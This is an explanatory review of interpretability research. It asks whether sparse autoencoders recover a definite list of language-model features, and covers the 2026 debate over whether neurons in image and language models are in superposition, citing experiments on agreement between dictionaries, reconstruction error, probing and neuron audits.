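An SAE can get good label scores on a random network, so these scores cannot show whether a language model has a definite list of features. Agreement between SAEs is a better test. If a model's activations are made up of sparse features from a single correct list, SAEs with different sizes and random starting points should find many of the same directions. A large enough SAE should also reconstruct the activations almost completely.

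In practice, SAEs agree only partly, and every dictionary so far leaves something out. Each of these failures has three possible explanations:

- Poor training. The model has a definite list of sparse features, but the SAE's objective, settings or training data keep it from finding them.
- Features that are not sparse. Part of the activation is not a sum of a few directions, so no sparse dictionary can capture it.
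- No unique list. Several different dictionaries describe the activations equally well.

Better SAEs would solve only the problem of poor training.

### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, one entry of a small dictionary becomes several narrower entries in a larger one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, that became three entries in a larger dictionary: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes plain text. All four labels can be correct, but the number of features then depends on the size of the dictionary.

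Absorption is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a dictionary with a general entry for words that start with L and a specific entry for "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the general one may stay off.

The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the model represents "lion" as the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for the initial L and one for the animal. If each vector has its own entry, both entries are active at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the "lion" entry points along the sum instead, it reconstructs the activation by itself at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The SAE loses no information this way, but the "starts with L" entry is now off for "lion". An analyst who reads only the texts on which that entry is active will not see the problem. An entry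 labelled "deception" could miss a common kind of deception in the same way.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a general entry disappeared and then came back. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. The table shows the share of inputs with each two-letter prefix that activated the entry for the initial letter "a" in Google's Gemini Embedding 2.

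| Dictionary size | ab- | ah- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

The 2,048-entry dictionary had separate entries for ab-, ap- and as-, each of which also contained some of the direction for "a". The 131,072-entry dictionary had both the general entry and the narrow ones. But the largest SAE could use 128 entries per text, while the two smaller ones could use only 32. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same allowance, the dip disappeared, so the general feature had gone missing because of a training setting. For most models, however, nobody knows how many features are active at once, or therefore which setting is right.

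### Entries that combine other entries

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. To test for completeness, they trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, and added entries from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. If an added entry improves the reconstruction, it supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, it duplicates information in existing entries, and they replace the entries it resembles with it.

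Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest entries in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Some entries in larger dictionaries also resembled several entries in a smaller one, as if the larger SAE had combined them. This is harder to reconcile with a fixed list of features than the gaps in a small dictionary, which are to be expected.

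A larger SAE can learn combinations of features in place of the basic features themselves. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape using two active entries. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, needs only one active entry. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the larger dictionary, even though describing colour and shape separately is simpler.

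The researchers looked for such combinations in a real dictionary by training a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary instead of on activations. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and used about four for each direction. It broke the entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of an entry's parts picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the entries of ordinary SAEs of similar size.

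This shows that many entries are not atomic, but not that their parts are the model's own units. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so "German" and "scientist" leave much of the "Einstein" direction unexplained. A separate direction for Einstein is useful to a model that stores particular facts about him. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a canonical list and advise choosing a size to suit the task. Their colour example suggests a fault in the training objective, which counts as poor training. It is not obvious how to fix this, because the preference for sparsity behind the fault also selects one dictionary from the infinitely many that reconstruct the activations.

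### The same data with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. They then matched the two SAEs' entries one to one so that matched entries were as similar as possible. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

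Two SAEs with 32,768 entries, trained with different random seeds on an MLP of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their entries. Two with 131,072 entries, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the entries in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs trained with the older absolute-value penalty overlapped more than those that keep only the k largest strengths. Earlier studies of small dictionaries trained with that penalty had found an overlap of over 90% in GPT-2.

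Some of the unmatched entries were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Any single run therefore misses some features that a person could easily understand. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the training objective's many local optima, which are solutions that no small adjustment improves.

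In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) asked which entries fail to recur. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries, and measured how often each entry in one SAE had a similar decoder direction in the other 95. On average, an entry had a match in about 75% of them. Most entries belonged to one of two groups, a large one that recurred in nearly every run and a smaller one that recurred in almost none.

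The unstable entries had less effect on the model. Because they are active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable ones, but this still did much less damage to reconstruction and next-word prediction. Unstable entries also tended to respond to the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable entries.

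The unstable entries did not recur individually, but together they occupied much the same subspace in every run. SAEs may therefore divide one region of activation space in different ways, much as two people can draw different pairs of axes on the same sheet of paper. That would favour the explanation that no unique list exists, at least for this group. But the subspace is large, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of GPT-2's 768, so some overlap between runs is unsurprising. Also, when the researchers planted features in a low-dimensional subspace of artificial data, the SAEs again recovered the subspace but not the individual features, even though a true list existed. A model could likewise have a definite list that the SAE cannot recover from its activations.

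Too little data can also cause disagreement. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of dictionary entries that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million, so a researcher who tracked only reconstruction error would have stopped training long before the dictionary stabilized.

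Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data converges to the same features as one trained on all of it, as the data grow, if four conditions hold:

- Both SAEs have the same objective.
- The samples are large enough for averages over them to settle.
- Training reaches the best solution for the sample.
- Only one set of features is best.

If two SAEs with the same objective still differ after training on a great deal of data, one of the last two conditions must be false. Paulo and Belrose's SAEs for Pythia were trained on 8 billion tokens and shared only 42% of their entries, so a shortage of data probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

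### The case for a definite list

Peng and colleagues interpret the same evidence more optimistically. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K features from a list of M, and that the features' directions overlap little enough that their strengths can be recovered. They also assume that the inputs cover every combination of K features at sufficiently varied strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe all the activations with fewer than K active entries, and that any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K active entries on some inputs.

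Their example is someone who has always seen trees next to sidewalks and invents a single word for the pair. The word is convenient until the person sees a tree on its own and has to describe it as a sidewalk-tree without the sidewalk. Separate words are more efficient when the parts sometimes occur separately.

This result assumes a fixed list of features, so it does not show that language models have one, but it does lead to predictions. Peng and colleagues prove that, with the right sparsity, a dictionary that is too small still finds the most common features, and larger dictionaries keep these and add rarer ones. Small and large SAEs should therefore share entries, and so should SAEs trained on different texts.

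Both predictions held fairly well in the two embedding models. About 70% of the directions in 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 entries. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59% of directions matched. For principal components, which also depend on the data but do not involve sparsity, the share was mostly zero and never above 15%. Similarity between the texts therefore cannot explain the matches by itself.

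These results are the best evidence so far that sparse features form a definite list. But they come from embedding models, and the main tests vary the dictionary size and the texts rather than the seed. Peng and colleagues recommend testing residual streams next. Some evidence from language models already counts against a definite list. In Pythia, Paulo and Belrose found that allowing more active entries reduced the overlap between dictionaries trained from different seeds, whereas in the embedding models allowing more active entries restored a missing feature.

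The theory's guarantees are also strongest for common features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls off as 1/i², the number of features the theorem guarantees grows with the square root of the dictionary size, so a dictionary 100 times as large is certain to contain only about ten times as many. Simulated SAEs recovered far more than this minimum. But a feature that matters for safety may be rare, and under this theory SAEs should find rare features last.

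### What dictionaries leave out

Agreement between dictionaries concerns only the part of the activation that they reconstruct. Researchers at OpenAI found that the reconstruction error falls as dictionaries grow, but approaches a level above zero. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the remaining error in SAEs for two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B.

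Engels and colleagues first tried to predict the SAE's error vector from the original activation with a linear function. If an SAE has not learned certain linear features, this function should partly predict their contribution to the error. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, but the rest, which they call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers when the number of active entries was held fixed. Larger and smaller SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens.

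In other tests, new SAEs trained on the nonlinear part of the error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for SAEs trained on the linear part, and their entries were somewhat harder to interpret. Restoring the nonlinear part to the reconstruction improved next-word prediction about as much as expected from its size.

One possible cause of the residue is a weak encoder, which fails to choose the best combination of entries from a good dictionary. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination, which reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. A better dictionary might still help. Otherwise, the constant residue suggests that some of the activation is dense or nonlinear, and the researchers propose adding a small, always-active component to the SAE. The residue does not count against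 linear features in general, because a linear function of the activation predicts its squared length almost perfectly, as one would expect if most of the activation were a sum of nearly perpendicular features.

The usual score for the effect of the residue on the model makes it look small. Researchers replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions and measure the model's prediction loss. They compare the increase with the damage from replacing the layer's activations with zeros:

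loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss).

If a model's normal loss is 2, its loss with the SAE's reconstruction is 2.5, and its loss with the activations replaced by zeros is 12, the score is 95%. But using zeros practically destroys the model, so almost any reasonable reconstruction scores well by comparison. An increase in loss from 2 to 2.5 can undo most of what a model gained in the later part of its training.

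A more informative measure is how much training compute a new model would need to reach the loss that the original model has with the SAE inserted. By this measure, inserting an SAE with 16 million entries at just one layer reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with about 10% of its compute. This does not mean that 90% of GPT-4's features were missing, because the relation between compute and loss is far from proportional. Likewise, a score of 95% does not mean that a dictionary contains 95% of the features. Researchers who trace circuits through several dictionaries at once may lose more at every layer.

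### Comparisons with simple probes

An imperfect dictionary might still be useful. Lewis Smith's team at Google DeepMind tested this on a practical problem, recognising harmful intent in users' prompts. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025), they compared ordinary linear probes, which read the whole activation, with sparse probes, which read a few SAE entries. The test used kinds of jailbreak that were absent from training (jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The team expected a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts to be less likely to learn accidental patterns. But the SAE probes did worse than the ordinary probes, which were nearly perfect. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

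Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison using 113 yes/no classification tasks on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks included predicting whether an athlete plays basketball and whether a headline appeared on the front page. Each SAE probe used the 16 or 128 entries whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The alternatives were logistic regression on the full activation and four other standard classifiers.

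The experiment imitates a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data and applies it to new examples. It tests whether adding SAE probes to the options improves the results. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them to the options slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them brought no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up only 5% of the data.

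Validation data could not identify the best method when the training labels contained errors or the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. Logistic regression did better on average in both situations. In one task, the probes had to recognise the phrase "living room" in a different language from the training examples. The eight features most useful in training included one for objects related to scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature for mentions of living rooms raised the probability of ranking a true example above a false one by 0.024. The SAE probe had therefore picked up the kind of accidental pattern that sparse concepts should help to avoid. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness.

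Researchers disagreed about whether these failures count against the premises. In the discussion of the DeepMind post, interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that sparse probing does not test whether SAEs decompose activations correctly. Even with a perfect dictionary, a probe restricted to a few entries might generalise no better than one without that restriction. Another commenter suggested that a model's concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from that of the people who labelled the data. A supervised probe can fit the human concept directly, so an SAE could find the model's concept perfectly and still score lower. A co-author of the post replied that a slightly lower score would have been acceptable, but that the large gap suggested the SAE had not found the right concepts.

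Marks seems right about the logic. The probing results show that current SAEs are a poor choice for detecting a known concept with labelled examples, but they do not favour any of the three explanations. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a test more informative about dictionaries in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated over 380,000 sentences from a grammar that controls four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. This let them set how often values of two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together and check whether an SAE still separated them.

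Linear probes tracked the concepts much better than single SAE entries did, so the information was linearly readable in the activations. Most entries responded to only one concept, but each concept involved many entries, and a probe needed at least ten entries before adding more made little difference. Most methods, including supervised probes, got worse when the correlation between two concepts exceeded about 0.5. Steering with one entry usually changed several concepts, even when the entry had seemed specific to one. These results are consistent with the weak linear hypothesis but contradict the assumption that one entry corresponds to one controllable concept.

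Better scores on the usual tests may not solve this. Chiaburu and colleagues, whose image SAEs gave unrelated results on different standard scores, also built a more direct measure of interpretability. A language model infers an entry's meaning from captions of small patches in five images that strongly activate the entry, then predicts its activity on patches from other images. A user survey supported the measure, but none of the standard scores the team examined correlated with it. The team argues that sparsity, nearly perpendicular directions and good reconstruction of activations don't guarantee that people can understand a dictionary's entries.

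### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could separate the three explanations by training many SAEs on the same activations, with different seeds, and comparing their losses as well as their entries. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Test | Poor training | Features not sparse | No unique list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two dictionaries that disagree | One has a clearly lower loss, or both are well above the best possible | Both leave a similar residue | Both reach the same, lowest possible loss |
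| Train with more data and a better search | Dictionaries become more alike and the residue shrinks | The residue stays | Dictionaries stay different |
| Add a small component that is always active | Little change | The residue falls sharply | Little change in agreement |

Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for a real model, so the same tests would have to run on artificial activations with known structure: one case with a unique sparse list, one with a sparse list plus a dense component, and one in which several lists fit equally well. This control matters because an SAE can fail almost completely even when a unique sparse answer exists, as most types of SAE did on the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues.

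Gerasimov and colleagues ran part of such an experiment on GPT-2. They pooled the entries from many seeds, built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. A dictionary of stable entries therefore scores almost the same on the objective as one that includes the usual unstable entries, as one would expect if the unstable part had no unique solution. A definite list of features better explains the large stable part, while neither a unique nor a non-unique list of sparse features explains the constant residue in Gemma. Each explanation may be right about a different part of the activation.

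Even complete agreement between seeds would not prove that a dictionary matches the model's computation. Every run might learn an entry for "blue square" because they all use the same sparsity penalty. To find out whether the model treats colour and shape separately, researchers would have to change only the colour inside the model and check whether the later layers respond correctly for every shape.

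### Finding concepts without labels

The strongest argument for SAEs is that, unlike probes, they can find concepts nobody was looking for. Peng and colleagues cite a 2025 paper whose title states this position, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. The DeepMind author who replied to Marks also thought most of the good applications were in discovery and generating hypotheses.

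A dictionary can aid discovery without being unique or complete. The entry for countries in Supreme Court citations is a useful clue even if it doesn't appear in SAEs trained with other seeds, and researchers can look for more clues by training with more seeds. Each clue still needs a separate test. A commenter on the DeepMind post compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which help people explore data without revealing its true categories. The commenter also doubted that SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that only examine a model's outputs, which often require fewer resources.

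Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to discovering unexpected problems, and more to cases where people know what they want to remove but have no data that isolate it. In one experiment, he and his colleagues had a classifier that wrongly relied on gender. They judged from the labels which SAE entries concerned gender and switched those off, without any examples that separated gender from the intended task. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought and that this weakens the evidence, but he maintains that the approach could help where no such shortcut exists.

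Switching off entries to remove a concept depends on the labels more than discovery does. If another entry has absorbed part of the gender concept, switching off the entries labelled "gender" leaves that part in place. Discovery is less reliable for rarely active entries, which tend to recur least across seeds. A search for an unusual and dangerous behaviour would probably depend on such entries, so failing to find one in a single dictionary is weak evidence that the behaviour is absent.

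## The 2026 dispute over whether neurons are in superposition

Researchers train dictionaries because they believe a network's own neurons are too tangled to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputed this. Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, helped create this belief when he and Olah studied the image-model neurons that became the classic examples of superposition. He now argues that they misread those examples, and that most neurons have a single function that a person can understand, even in models with trillions of parameters. If he is right, researchers may not need to train a second network to find the parts of the one they are studying.

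### How features could share neurons

Suppose an MLP has two neurons but has to represent cats, boats and violins, which almost never occur together. It can activate neuron 1 for cats, neuron 2 for boats, and both for violins. If n₁ and n₂ are the two activations, a later layer can recover all three:

- cats = ReLU(n₁ − n₂)
- boats = ReLU(n₂ − n₁)
- violins = ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1)

A violin gives n₁ = n₂ = 1, so the readings are 0, 0 and 1. The scheme fails only when a cat and a boat appear together, because the later layer's readings then indicate a violin.

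If networks do this on a large scale, many neurons should respond to unrelated things, as neuron 1 does to cats and violins. The groupings should be arbitrary, since the network could just as well have used both neurons for cats. Some later unit should read the combination, because otherwise storing violins this way would be useless. Cammarata agrees that many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, but denies that the groupings are arbitrary and, in the most famous case, that anything reads the combination.

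### The car among the dogs

That case comes from InceptionV1, a Google image classifier from 2014. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. They used this circuit to introduce superposition in a 2020 article, *Zoom In*.

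Cammarata now reports that nothing reads that combination. It therefore cannot be a storage scheme like the one for violins, and he attributes the connections to ordinary generalisation and composition. He never saw another circuit of this kind, and he knows of nobody who has published one.

The best-known polysemantic neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata found that it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Someone who looked only at the images would list two unrelated concepts instead of this one visual property.

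Without these examples, the case for superposition is weaker, but networks may still use it. In the toy experiments of Elhage and colleagues, neurons represented features in superposition when training rewarded it. But the field has lost its main example of a large network doing this on real data.

### The same network with a better architecture

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. This also seemed to support superposition, since researchers could explain it by saying the network had too many features for its neurons. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak interpretability tools, which made those layers look even less coherent.

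To test this, he retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. He finds 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. A shortage of neurons would have affected both versions, so it cannot by itself explain why the original was so much harder to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the toy model of superposition, a network with little space packs unrelated features together. In Cammarata's small networks, each neuron instead covers a broader concept, such as cars in general, while his larger networks have several neurons for particular kinds of car.

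This is the best-controlled part of his argument, though a person still has to judge what counts as "easily interpretable". The result may also depend on the task. A language model has to predict text about almost anything, so its features may be more likely to share neurons than those of an image classifier, which has a limited set of categories to tell apart.

### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

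Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron acquires related uses, which can lead to further uses. One language-model neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". An investigator who saw only the finished neuron would find no obvious connection between "iy" and "do it yourself".

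The essay reports the same pattern in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1 architecture, whose late layers are still messy. Cammarata followed the least legible neurons he could find and saw them expand into neighbouring concepts. The concepts each neuron grouped together could be traced through its development, unlike the pairing of cats with violins.

Explanations of this kind are easy to invent afterwards, because a few steps can link almost any two concepts. Records from training are better evidence, since they show whether the intermediate use came first. Researchers could also use a control like those for random networks, mixing real pairs of uses with randomly matched pairs and checking whether people find the real ones easier to connect.

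### Counting jobs in Qwen3-32B

For language models, Cammarata relies mainly on audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its neurons differ slightly from the ReLU neurons of the original transformer. Each one reads the residual stream h along two directions, g and u, and multiplies the results:

a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h), where SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The neuron then adds a·w to the stream, where w is its fixed output vector. SiLU stays near zero for very negative inputs and is close to x for large positive ones, so g·h works as a gate. If the gate reading is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when the other reading is 2 and about −5.7 when it is −2. In the second case, the neuron adds about 5.7 times −w. Cammarata therefore treats the positive and negative sides as separate "poles", which may have different functions.

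He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones, and that about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand 2 to 4%. Studies from 2023 had found neurons far less interpretable. Anthropic researchers gave the median neuron in a one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

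Cammarata calls the new audits preliminary, and the percentages depend on how weak an activation he includes. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An auditor could count one function or three, depending on the cutoff. His tool also counted some of this neuron's activity as unrelated because it failed to detect that the next word was "boat". In small samples that he examined more closely, considering only strong activations, he judged that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

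The 90% figure is therefore a poor measure of superposition. A neuron with two related jobs falls outside the 90% but doesn't contradict Cammarata's theory, which is about why jobs share a neuron. Conversely, a neuron with one common job and a very rare, unrelated one might be included in the 90%, even though it would support the rival theory.

### Switching off nine neurons in ten

The essay's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each MLP layer into many small MLPs, called experts, and uses a router to send each token to only a few of them.

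Tigges and colleagues first tested how many active neurons the model needs. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts on each forward pass, the model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. Neurons apparently have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which suggests that investigators can concentrate on those activations. But a small percentage increase in loss can accompany a larger drop in ability, as it did when researchers inserted SAEs into GPT-4.

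The researchers next examined what a neuron does when it is strongly active. For a given activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used its output, then grouped similar traces into what they call modes. The main criterion is therefore the neuron's role in the computation, and the similarity of the texts that activate it is secondary. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal importance. The exceptions included a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for "tornado". Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

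Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. The researchers switched the neuron off, put the simulated values in its place and measured how much of the damage this repaired. It repaired 73% of what could be repaired.
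- An agent wrote new text to activate the neuron. The text activated it more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Comparison with random text is an easy test of the description, since very little random text mentions Colorado. Distinguishing text about Colorado from text about Utah would be a stricter test. Good descriptions also do not show that neurons are special, because many entries in Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs had good descriptions too.

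The simulation is a more demanding test, because the description has to predict both how strong an activation is and at which token it occurs. The 73% is a share of the damage that the best possible simulation could repair. If that were 80% of the total damage, this simulation would repair 0.73 × 0.8, or about 58%, of the total.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already shown that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE entries, and had built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. Researchers had used SAEs to trace circuits partly because they expected circuits made of neurons to be unmanageably large.

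### What a neuron adds to the stream

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) judges a neuron by what it contributes to the model's output, whereas most earlier studies judged it by the texts that activate it. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so Shone and Dunlap could interpret that vector and then test their interpretation by switching the neuron off or moving its output to another layer.

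One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in response to a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to a prompt about the fourth Gospel, whose author is John. An investigator who compared only the prompts would probably call the neuron polysemantic. An automatic description based on the texts that activate the neuron does not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. This is more direct evidence against superposition than a count of how many jobs each neuron has. In the cat-and-violin scheme, neuron 1 has to contribute to the readings for both cats and violins, and its output vector would carry both concepts whenever it was active. The measure could still miss a concept if a neuron contributes only a small part of it and many other neurons supply the rest.

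Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Earlier studies had suggested that representations change between layers, which would require a separate translation for each layer. If the meaning stays fixed, a label for an early neuron's output remains useful in later layers, and investigators can compare neurons throughout most of the model. They also studied facts that depend on many neurons, which concerns locality more than superposition.

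### More neurons per token in larger models

Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figures came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It kept the limit of a 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model needed on each token to stay within it.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 286,000 per token, compared with about 14,000 in the smallest. The number needed per token rose with model size in all four families of dense models, which do not divide their MLPs into experts.

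| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 600 million to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The original result for Qwen3.6 also looks less sparse when one counts all the active neurons. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or about 7.8%, but left intact a shared expert that processes every token. If one includes the shared expert's neurons, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If one instead ranks all the active neurons together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same limit.

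The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In mixture-of-experts models, an expert's neurons activate most strongly on only a few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens the router sends to that expert. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the inputs. The group did not run this check on Qwen3.6, where the choice of expert depends much less on token identity, so the result may not apply there.

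These numbers are evidence against the idea that large models are simple, but they provide little evidence about superposition, because each of the 286,000 neurons could have a single clear function. An investigator would then understand every neuron and still need a very long explanation for a single token. The figure of 286,000 also may not be the minimum, since choosing neurons by their effect on the output might require fewer than choosing them by activation strength.

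The count also measures something different from what Arora and colleagues studied. Their circuits include the neurons that matter for one behaviour, such as answering a particular kind of question, while the 286,000 are the neurons that keep the model's predictions on general text nearly intact. Both results can be right if each behaviour uses a modest number of neurons and ordinary text requires many behaviours at once.

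### Where rare features could hide

The theory of superposition gives the strongest reason for doubt. Features can share a neuron well only if they seldom occur together, so any second, unrelated feature is likely to be rare, and an audit of the neuron's typical strong activations could easily miss it.

Average loss also changes little when a rare feature is removed. Suppose a model's normal loss is 2, and switching off weak activations destroys an ability that matters on one token in 10,000, raising the loss on those tokens by 5. The average loss rises by only 0.0005, or 0.025%. The 2.9% rise that Tigges and colleagues reported could therefore include the loss of more than a hundred such abilities. Their ablation may not have done any such damage. Researchers could find out by repeating it on tests of unusual abilities and measuring each ability separately.

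In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), LessWrong user testingthewaters raises a related objection, arguing that interpretability should help to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so it matters a great deal which texts the researchers used. The post proposes tests with random strings of words, jailbreaks, system prompts, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. It also suggests comparing an explanation of the model's behaviour with what one could guess from reading the prompt alone. If a neuron's description holds for ordinary web pages but not for jailbreaks, a safety team can't rely on it in the cases where they need it most.

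MIT Technology Review also reported objections from established researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the outlook for interpretability.

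These comments came in October, before the companion paper and Shone and Dunlap's work, and "a hunch" no longer fairly describes the evidence on language models. Hilton's objection still stands because it is about how much researchers have explained, not whether the parts are readable. Even with a complete list of labelled neurons, researchers would still need to explain how the neurons work together. Cammarata concedes that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that he does not know how much combinations of neurons matter.

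### Clean neurons in a crowded stream

Superposition could be absent from neurons but present in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, defends this position for well-trained models that are close to full capacity. (A model with plenty of spare room has no need to compress anything.) She gives four reasons:

- Superposition in both places would cause too much interference.
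- The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.
- A network could correct the errors that interference causes, but the correction would probably cost more than it is worth.
- One form of parameter decomposition found fewer active parts in a model's MLPs than the MLPs have neurons.

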